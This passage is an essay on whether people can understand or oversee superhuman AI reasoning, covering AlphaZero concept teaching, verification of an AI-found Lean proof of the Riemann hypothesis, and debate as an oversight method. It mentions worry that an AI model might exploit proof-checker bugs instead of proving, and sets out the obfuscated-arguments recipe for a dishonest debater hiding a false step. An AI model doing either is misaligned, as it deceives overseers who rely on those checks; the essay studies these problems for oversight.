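The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that at least one is. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can grasp, and a monkey's is closed to things that we can, so our own minds presumably have limits too. His example was the relation between the brain and consciousness, and his argument has three main premises:

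- Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness.
- We learn about consciousness by introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, and about the brain by observing it, which doesn't show us consciousness.
- When we invent concepts to explain what we observe in the brain, we get only more concepts of the same physical kind.

McGinn concluded that we can never grasp the property that connects the two, although there is nothing miraculous about it. The third premise is the weakest. Physicists have invented concepts, such as quantum states, that resemble nothing people can see, and it is hard to know in advance where such invention stops. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with animals, because a monkey can't even understand the question about electrons, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it.

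The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he calls humans "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any mind can. One of his arguments goes roughly like this:

- A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
- Thinking is a physical process, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process.
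- A person can do whatever a universal computer does, with enough time and paper.
- So other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can make up the difference with machines.

Deutsch adds that if something lay permanently beyond human explanation, believing in it would be much like believing in the supernatural.

*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) gives several reasons to doubt this optimism. The physicist David Wolpert wonders whether there are ways of thinking that are as basic as asking questions but that we can't even conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no concept of a question, let alone answers about physics. Wolpert isn't concerned with questions we can ask but not answer, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had. Dennett's objection to McGinn doesn't apply, because Wolpert is worried about things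 we would never think to ask about.

One of Wolpert's arguments is that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors only the abilities they needed to survive, together with any side effects of those abilities. If a complete science requires some further ability that was useless to hunter-gatherers, we probably don't have it. But hunter-gatherers had no use for quantum mechanics either, and their descendants discovered it. Wolpert recognises this, and suggests that tools, writing and culture extended the abilities we already had without necessarily giving us new kinds of ability. If he is right, what our ancestors needed is a poor guide to what we can understand.

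He also offers a statistical argument, which he calls "admittedly crude". Every other species that has lived on Earth has lacked the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. By Laplace's rule, if all *n* cases so far have a feature, the probability that the next one does too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a billion species, we almost certainly lack those abilities too. But the same calculation would have shown that humans would almost certainly never reach the Moon. Applying the rule this way treats us as a typical species, which Deutsch denies we are.

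Wolpert's most interesting argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every proof is a finite series of statements, and every statement is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. Ordinary speech has the same structure, and he suspects this is no coincidence. An ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might think itself lucky that the world could be described that way. Mathematicians do study infinitely long statements and other exotic objects, but they describe them in finite strings too. Wolpert admits that his own essay is also a finite string, so if he is right, it may leave out something important.

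This argument challenges Deutsch's premise that a computer can simulate any physical process. If parts of reality can't be described in finite strings of symbols, a computer can't simulate them. Nobody has shown that such parts exist, and Wolpert concedes that we may never be able to settle the question. He expects more intelligent successors, human or artificial, within 50 to 100 years, and suggests asking them. If they told us that some ideas were beyond us, we would have to decide whether to believe them.

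The dispute is narrower for someone overseeing an AI system that runs on ordinary computer chips. Such a system produces plans by manipulating finite strings of symbols, and an overseer with enough paper could carry out the same steps. The plan might still depend on features of the world that no string of symbols can describe, but the system would have no better access to them than she does. Deutsch therefore has good reason to say that she could reproduce the system's calculations, though it is less clear that she would understand them.

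### Working through the program by hand

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle objected to equating the two. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook for responding to Chinese characters. By following the rules, he could give perfect answers to questions in Chinese without understanding them.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studies a chess model that plays at grandmaster level and has 270 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone working out one of its moves by hand, using each parameter only once and at one second per parameter, would need more than eight and a half years without sleep. She would then know which move the model selects, but she would understand why no better than if she had read the move off a screen.

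She would fail some simple tests of understanding. If someone moved one pawn and asked whether the plan still worked, she would have to redo the calculation. She couldn't say which features of the position mattered, or apply what she had learned to her own games. When she accepts the move, she is still deferring to the program, though she now relies on her own calculation too.

A defender of Deutsch could reply that understanding another mind means coming to think as it does, rather than simulating it on paper, and that a universal explainer can do this by creating the right ideas in her own head. But the argument from universal computers shows only that a person with paper can carry out any program, not that her brain can adopt any way of thinking. Wolpert mentions that people can hold only about seven separate items in working memory. We often get round this by learning to see many items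 as one, as readers do with letters and words. McGinn and Deutsch disagree about whether we could always do so.

The objection from hand simulation defeats one argument for universal explanation, but it doesn't show that there is any concept humans can't learn. In practice, the overseer may not need to know who is right, because a concept that would take her forty years to learn is as useless to her this month as one she could never learn. It is more useful to find out how much people can learn from a machine in a reasonable time.

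### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

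The researchers defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. A concept gives each number a weight, usually zero, and the weighted total measures how strongly the concept is present. To find candidates, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had also explored. They looked for weights that made the total consistently higher along the preferred line than along the worse ones, or consistently lower, since the point of a plan may be to avoid something.

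Schut and colleagues next removed candidate concepts that weren't useful for teaching or that people probably already knew. They showed examples of each concept to another AI program that lacked it, and kept the concepts that helped the program play similar positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept concepts whose information appeared only in AlphaZero's.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board, and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

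For this reason, they taught with examples. The grandmasters first tried to find the best continuation in a set of positions. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives these scores:

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
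| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, and their average score rose from 24 percent to about 46 percent. But the samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions at each stage for three players and 16 for the fourth, who would then have improved by only one position.

The researchers compared each grandmaster's score only with that player's earlier score, so some of the improvement may not have come from learning the concepts. The later positions could have been easier, or the players might have learned only to distrust the obvious move. A control group of equally strong players who solved both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's solutions would have helped rule out these explanations. However, the grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

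The experiment is reasonable evidence that experts can learn things from a machine that they had not learned from other people. They probably learned something closer to a missing law than to a missing concept like electricity. Schut and colleagues report that AlphaZero's ideas often combined familiar chess concepts in ways that went against the usual human principles. The grandmasters already knew about attacking the king and regrouping pieces, but they did not know that regrouping was better in this kind of position.

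The results provide little evidence about whether there are concepts humans cannot grasp. A concept that no student could learn from examples would probably have failed the test with the other AI program, so no grandmaster would have seen it. The method also finds only concepts that show up as a simple weighted total. Lomasov and colleagues found signs of a larger gap in their own chess model. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people don't have, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

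The choice of students matters too. The researchers picked top grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's ideas might be just within their reach. A beginner would probably learn little from the same examples. A hospital might therefore do better to send a planning system's strangest proposals to a specialist than to explain them at length to a general manager.

Even after the lesson, three of the four grandmasters missed AlphaZero's move more often than they found it. But the scores measure how often they found a good move themselves, while an overseer only needs to recognise one that somebody else has found. In a test closer to the overseer's job, the grandmasters would see two moves, AlphaZero's and a plausible mistake, and say which one they would approve.

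## Accepting a proof nobody has read

Grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves to learn why they were good. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a far longer piece of machine reasoning before anyone understood it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and it came as about 17 million lines of code with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

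### What Alpöge released

We can predict how common prime numbers should be on average. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far their real distribution strays from that prediction. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of published results begin with the words "If the Riemann hypothesis is true".

The hypothesis concerns the *zeta function*, ζ(*s*). For numbers *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + … , and mathematicians extend it to every other complex number except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

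Alpöge's code fills 175,187 files. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end.

Press reports gave conflicting lengths for a prose version that Alpöge had drafted with Claude and kept back. Alpöge announced that it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he called this a "joke" on X three days later, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) reports in *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026) that Alpöge apologised but said he hadn't made the pages up and that they were just unfit to serve as a written proof.

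These accounts fit together if Alpöge padded the draft on purpose. He wrote that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had gone for length. The first theorem pauses to explain that a real number other than 1/2 is either bigger or smaller than 1/2. The figure of 60,000 is the only correction in print and rests on one news report, so the draft's true length remains uncertain. In any case, the length of a padded draft says very little about how long a readable proof would be. (A 940-page manuscript that also appeared in the news is a separate, unfinished attempt by Alessandro Maria Masullo, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains.)

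Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« C’était une blague »* that Alpöge also admitted his code was "full of junk" but stood by the proof.

### What the kernel does

The code is in Lean, a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians have used such programs for decades. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. AI systems have since made the work much faster. In 2026, Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

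Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals some number added to itself, so the proof can start from *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*. It then has to supply a number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. It supplies *m* + *n* and cites rules for rearranging sums to show that (*m* + *m*) + (*n* + *n*) equals (*m* + *n*) + (*m* + *n*).

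A small program called the *kernel* checks that each rule exists and fits the expression the proof applies it to. If the proof had supplied *m* × *n* instead, no rules would connect the two sides, and the kernel would reject it. The kernel can check the proof without any information about why *m* + *n* was a good idea or who thought of it.

A proof assistant can handle a proof from an untrustworthy source because its kernel checks the finished proof. As long as the kernel works, it doesn't matter if the AI model that searches for the proof makes mistakes or is deceptive, or if the tools that help it write Lean have faults. A computer can check a certificate of seventeen million lines in an afternoon, which no human reader could realistically do.

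The kernel takes a few axioms for granted. Someone could cheat by adding the Riemann hypothesis itself as an extra axiom, or by leaving a gap with Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, and Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. (The other four theorems include a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of similar functions.)

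### Four checks

Eight days before the announcement, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had set out four questions to ask about any proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, with about 2.5 million lines of code and over 700 contributors.

| Check | What it would catch | What people did for the Riemann proof |
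|---|---|---|
| The formal statement means what mathematicians mean | A proof of some other claim | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis |
| The code compiles | Broken code | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement | A library that gives the hypothesis's name to an easier claim | Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
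| The proof is valid | A false step that one checker misses | Several checkers went through the exported proof |

The second check can be hard to carry out. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 500 gigabytes. He also ran the code in a sandbox, which cuts a program off from the rest of the computer, because code from an AI system could in theory delete his files.

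But the last three checks don't require anyone to understand the mathematics. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) gives instructions for repeating them. Someone who had never heard of the zeta function could download the files, type a few commands on a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 threads, and use one of the checkers to confirm in under four minutes that the proof establishes the formal statement. To know what has been proved, she or someone she trusts still has to understand that statement.

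### Reading the statement

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is only one line long: for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Even this line takes some knowledge of Lean to read. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so the exceptions are −2, −4, −6 and so on. A reader who started counting at 1 would think they began at −4 and conclude that the statement was false, because −2 is a zero whose real part isn't 1/2. The condition that *s* is not 1 also looks odd, since the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

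The line also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. People can test a definition by using it as well as by reading it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced both this definition and a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. If the project's definitions had been badly wrong, that proof would probably have failed.

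A further check comes from *Robin's inequality*, a claim about ordinary whole numbers that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Write σ(*n*) for the sum of the numbers that divide *n*. For every *n* above 5,040:

σ(*n*) < *e*^γ × *n* × ln(ln *n*)

Here *e*^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, slightly over its limit of about 19,237. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, under its limit of about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formal proof to derive this inequality, and the result passed the checks too. Anyone who understands divisors and logarithms can read at least one consequence of the proof and try it on numbers she chooses.

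### How a statement can go wrong

Buzzard illustrates the danger with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. He gives two lines of Lean that seem to state the theorem, but they cover all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to compile.

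This slip could not lead to a bogus theorem, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *a*, *b* and *c* to be less than 0, the statement would be true because no natural number is less than 0. A short proof would compile and pass every mechanical check.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the one readers have in mind. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that for around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think it proved the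 conjecture.

Other statements are too long to read comfortably. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem when Buzzard wrote, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A *group* is a mathematical description of symmetry, and the theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the regular families. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

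Anyone who has to approve that statement is in much the same position as the hospital overseer with her 4,000-step schedule. Buzzard says the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is Axiom's proof of it. This is reasonable evidence because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the list wrong and the theorem unprovable. But the proof would not rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

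### When the checker has a bug

The mechanical checks depend on software that can be wrong. In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that Lean had marked a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, which Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof, so it would have been unwise to accept that proof just because it compiled.

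Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, had already published two reports on kernel bugs in August, according to his *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to.

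One protection is to check the same proof with kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages, since a bug in one will probably not be in the others. Breitner wanted a stronger protection, a kernel with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote one called con-leche under his supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are mathematical sets that make all of them true together. No sets make "0 = 1" true, so con-leche can't accept it.

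That guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. It also covers only con-leche's method, not the compiler that turns its code into a running program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same method. A bug would have to occur in two unrelated compilers to affect both versions.

There is also some circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. An AI model from the same company also wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof. Two independent kernels, nanoda and lean4lean, are useful because other people wrote them, and extra checkers add little if they all share a flaw. All of these kernels would be wrong about the Riemann proof only if it exploited a flaw in each one, which is very unlikely.

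No checker found an error in the proof, but the checks took longer than some headlines suggested. The joint certification of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, although Maier reports that the kernel was still checking the full export the next morning. By then it had accepted every file separately, and other kernels had accepted the whole export. The versions of con-leche and its Rust translation that came with Lean couldn't process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes.

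### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

Some philosophers deny that a correct formal derivation is all that mathematicians should want from a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue roughly as follows:

- Proof has a special status because it lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it.
- In principle, a mathematician can go back and check a proof herself, which requires that she can understand it.
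- Proofs also carry ideas that other mathematicians can discuss and use.
- Nobody can yet understand the AI proofs, so they do neither job.

De Toffoli and Duede accept that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually explain why such proofs are still reliable by saying that someone could in principle turn them into formal ones. De Toffoli and Duede think the many formal proofs coming from AI should make mathematicians question whether the formal version was ever the ideal.

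Mathematicians and philosophers had a similar argument about the *four-colour theorem*, according to which four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and a computer spent more than a thousand hours checking them, which nobody could repeat by hand.

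In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing what "proof" means. A traditional proof is *surveyable*: a mathematician can go over all of it in her mind. The computer's part of this proof was not surveyable, so mathematicians were relying on evidence that the machine had worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians with a genius among them called Simon. Simon's early proofs are brilliant, and everyone can follow them. Later he announces results whose proofs he says are too long to write out, and the others accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was the same form of justification, although people have better grounds for trusting computers.

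Paul Teller replied that being surveyable helps us find out whether something is a proof, but isn't part of what makes it one. On this view, Alpöge's code was a proof before anyone checked it and would remain one if nobody ever understood it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that ordinary proofs also rely on evidence that whoever did the calculations is reliable. A mathematician who adds a long column of figures trusts her own arithmetic because it has usually been right.

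Simon asks the other Martians to trust his announcements, but nobody has to trust Alpöge or Claude to accept the Riemann proof. Anyone with a large enough computer can run a kernel on the proof, and anyone who distrusts the available kernels can write another. Whoever does this still relies on a machine, so De Toffoli and Duede are right that she can't check the argument in her own head. But she can test that machine on thousands of other proofs, including deliberately false ones.

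People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, which is another reason not to call the result an "empty triumph". A mathematician whose paper assumes that the Riemann hypothesis is true can now drop that assumption. She only needs to know what the hypothesis is and that it is true.

The value of a formal proof depends partly on how much people doubted the theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so millions of lines confirming it are valuable only if people can use the code for something else. They think OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was different, because it settled whether an answer was correct when the written version was mostly incomprehensible. The Riemann proof is more like the Navier–Stokes one, since Alpöge withheld his prose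 draft and published only the code.

Mathematicians who accept the Riemann proof combine the two kinds of approval. Their approval of the statement is informed, because number theorists know what it means and would have objected if it had been a different claim, but their acceptance of the 17 million lines is deferential. That can reasonably satisfy an overseer who only has to say yes or no, but it gives someone who wants to know why the zeros lie on the line only a starting point.

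### Turning the code into mathematics

Mathematicians began explaining the proof almost immediately. By 20 November, the atlas *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had divided it into 14 components and given an outline:

- Methods from several areas of number theory show that certain weighted sums over primes can't rise too far on long stretches of the number line.
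- If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, these sums would have to behave differently there. So it has no such zero.
- Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros come in pairs, *s* and 1 − *s*. A zero with real part 0.4 would therefore have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second step has ruled out. The only real part left is 1/2.

The third step is easy to follow, and specialists understand the second. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first. On 22 November, Michael Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which he wrote with three AI systems. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen claims in the language of classical number theory. It doesn't prove any of them outright. Readers will understand much better what the proof has to establish,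 but will still need the Lean code to know that it succeeds.

The code quickly became shorter. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers first tried deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, but they could remove only about 8 percent, and the result never compiled. Then on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Another version, of about 300,000 lines, includes notes for human readers.

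The statement was identical in the new version, so nobody had to reread it. Rubinstein ran the mechanical checks again, and by the next day all six kernels he used had accepted the shorter proof. Jay estimates that the new proof corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but he bases this on the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, since a compact line of code can contain more mathematics than a padded one.

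Shortening a proof doesn't always make it useful to people. After a company used AI to formalise a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the human team already working on it tried to tidy the code. Avigad and colleagues report that the team found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also name successes, such as OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians understood and built on. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

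It is unclear how much of the Riemann proof will be new to mathematicians once they understand it. Tony Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. The joint certification refers to "new ideas". Both could be right if the proof combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as AlphaZero's plans did. In that case, mathematicians mainly lack time and a good exposition, and some may fully understand the proof before long. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler.

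### Plans without a formal statement

A similar method could help the hospital overseer a little. Suppose the planning system gives her a machine-checked proof that its 4,000-step schedule finishes by 30 June and never puts two crews in the same ward, provided that every step stays within its stated range of days. She can read that claim in a minute without reading the schedule. If only delays and clashes could make the schedule worth less than 8 to her, the proof would be enough for her to choose it over plan B, which is worth 7.

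But the proof is about a description of the hospital. If the ducts are described as taking four to nine days and they actually take twenty, the proof remains valid and the wards open late. No kernel can supply evidence about how long the ducts take, so the overseer needs to get it elsewhere. Mathematicians don't have this problem with the Riemann hypothesis, because the zeta function is completely determined by its definition.

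She would also have to say formally what she wants. A schedule that closes the operating theatres and sends every patient home would satisfy the requirement "No patient waits more than two hours for an operating theatre". The Fermat statement has a similar fault, in that a case nobody had in mind changes what the words mean. Number theorists can usually spot such a case in a two-line statement about whole numbers. But a full statement of what patients and staff need from a hospital would be longer than the definitions of the sporadic groups, and the overseer would probably still have left something out.

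## Judging a long argument by questioning it

The hospital overseer can't state formally everything that patients and staff need, so a machine-checked proof will settle only some of her doubts about the schedule. For the rest, she can question the planning system, or listen while a second system questions it. A logically omniscient overseer wouldn't need to do this, but she isn't one, so how much she gains depends on which claims a limited judge can check with help. Some results in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, show that such a judge can check more than one might expect.

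### Short certificates and long games

Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows like 2ⁿ. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

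*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient method can check. "Can anyone complete this sudoku?" is in NP because a completed grid proves that the answer is yes. Finding the certificate may still be very hard. In 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about whether a machine could quickly find any proof of up to *n* symbols. Aaronson explains that this is essentially the modern question of whether everything easy to check is also easy to find, and most complexity theorists assume the answer is no.

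Many claims, such as the claim that White can force a win in a long game, have no known short certificate. A single line of play, like Krabbé's 517 moves, isn't enough because it leaves out Black's other defences. Such claims are typical of *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A computer can find out who wins by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory for the next.

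Counting problems are also in PSPACE. If each of the overseer's 4,000 steps can be on time or late, a computer could go through all the combinations, keeping a running total of those in which the work finishes by 30 June. It would need little memory but far more time than anyone has.

### Checking by random questions

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a weak checker can verify any claim in PSPACE by questioning a powerful prover it doesn't trust. He built on a method for counting problems by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Computer scientists write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for *interactive proofs*. The checker has to choose some of its questions at random and accept a tiny risk of being fooled.

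A job with two steps can show how the counting method works. Let *x* be 0 if the first step is on time and 1 if it is late, and let *y* do the same for the second step. Suppose the job finishes on time unless both steps are late. The formula 1 − *xy* is then 1 when the job is on time and 0 when it is late. Adding up its values over the four combinations of *x* and *y* gives 3, the number of combinations in which the job is on time. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that this number is 4.

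1. The checker asks for the sum over both values of *y*, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 2 − *x*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it sends a different straight-line formula, such as the constant 2.
2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 57. The prover's formula gives 2, while the true one gives −55. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the prover had at most one chance in 101 of being right at the chosen point.
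3. The prover now has to defend the false claim that the sum is 2 when *x* is 57. The checker asks for a formula in *y*, and the prover again has to send a false one. The checker picks a random *y*, say 20, and works out for itself that 1 − 57 × 20 is −1,139. The prover's formula will almost certainly give something else.

The checker can be confident in the total without adding it up, because the prover's lie has at most a 2 in 101 chance of going undetected, and a wider range of random numbers makes that chance much smaller. With thousands of steps the formulas are more complicated, but the number of questions grows only about as fast as the length of the formula describing the job.

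This method shows that a judge can sometimes check a claim far too big for her to work through, if she can make a liar commit to one false statement after another until she reaches one she can test. An overseer can't use the method directly, because she would need to turn her question into a formula and an honest prover would have to compute the enormous sum.

### Two debaters and one line of play

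Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a version for human judges in which an opponent takes over the job of exposing lies. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which system said the most useful true things, and one system's win is the other's loss. They meant this as a way to train AI systems, hoping that a system rewarded for winning debates would learn to give honest answers. Their central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

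Suppose one debater says White wins a certain game and the other says Black does. The game has 40 turns, with 30 possible moves at each, so there are 30⁴⁰ lines of play, or about 10⁵⁹, and the right answer depends on the whole tree. The debaters can play the game, each choosing moves for the side it favours. The judge sees a single line of 40 moves and needs to know only the rules. If White has a forced win and its debater plays perfectly, that debater wins whatever the other one does.

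Irving and his co-authors prove that, with perfect play, debates of this kind let an efficient judge settle any question in PSPACE. With weaker play, a debate's outcome is less reliable, because a debater who is right about the position can still blunder and lose.

Debaters can also narrow down a disagreement about a large calculation. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If one debater says there are 169, it has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above, for example 95 and 74. The other debater disputes the second number, which should be 73. They keep halving the range, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, such as 511. The judge finds that 511 is 7 times 73, so the first debater loses.

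The overseer could use the same idea informally. Suppose a critic says that the schedule will keep ward 5 closed for an extra fortnight, and the planning system replies that the ducts will be in by 3 May. The critic answers that the ducts can't go in before the wiring inspection and that the inspector is on leave that week. The overseer can then learn something important about a 4,000-step plan with one call to the inspector.

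Debate also helps her assess the claim that the schedule has no serious problems, which she couldn't test by looking up steps herself. If a capable critic would gain by finding a serious problem but doesn't find one, that is evidence that there isn't one. The evidence is stronger the more likely the critic was to find such a problem if it existed.

### An error that neither side can find

In the argument about primes, the second debater had to know which half of the range contained the false count. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics, dishonest debaters could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

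RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers use as a challenge. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can say that it is prime, split the possible smaller factors into two ranges, and claim that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to keep identifying which one as the ranges shrink.

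Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard. Their more general recipe starts with a debater who wants to defend a false statement *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that both sides think is about 50 percent likely, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Together these imply *F*. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. After ten rounds it has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

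A judge who checked 100 of these claims at random would miss the false one about nine times in ten. Her evidence would then be the same as if the argument were sound and a dishonest opponent insisted that it had an error somewhere.

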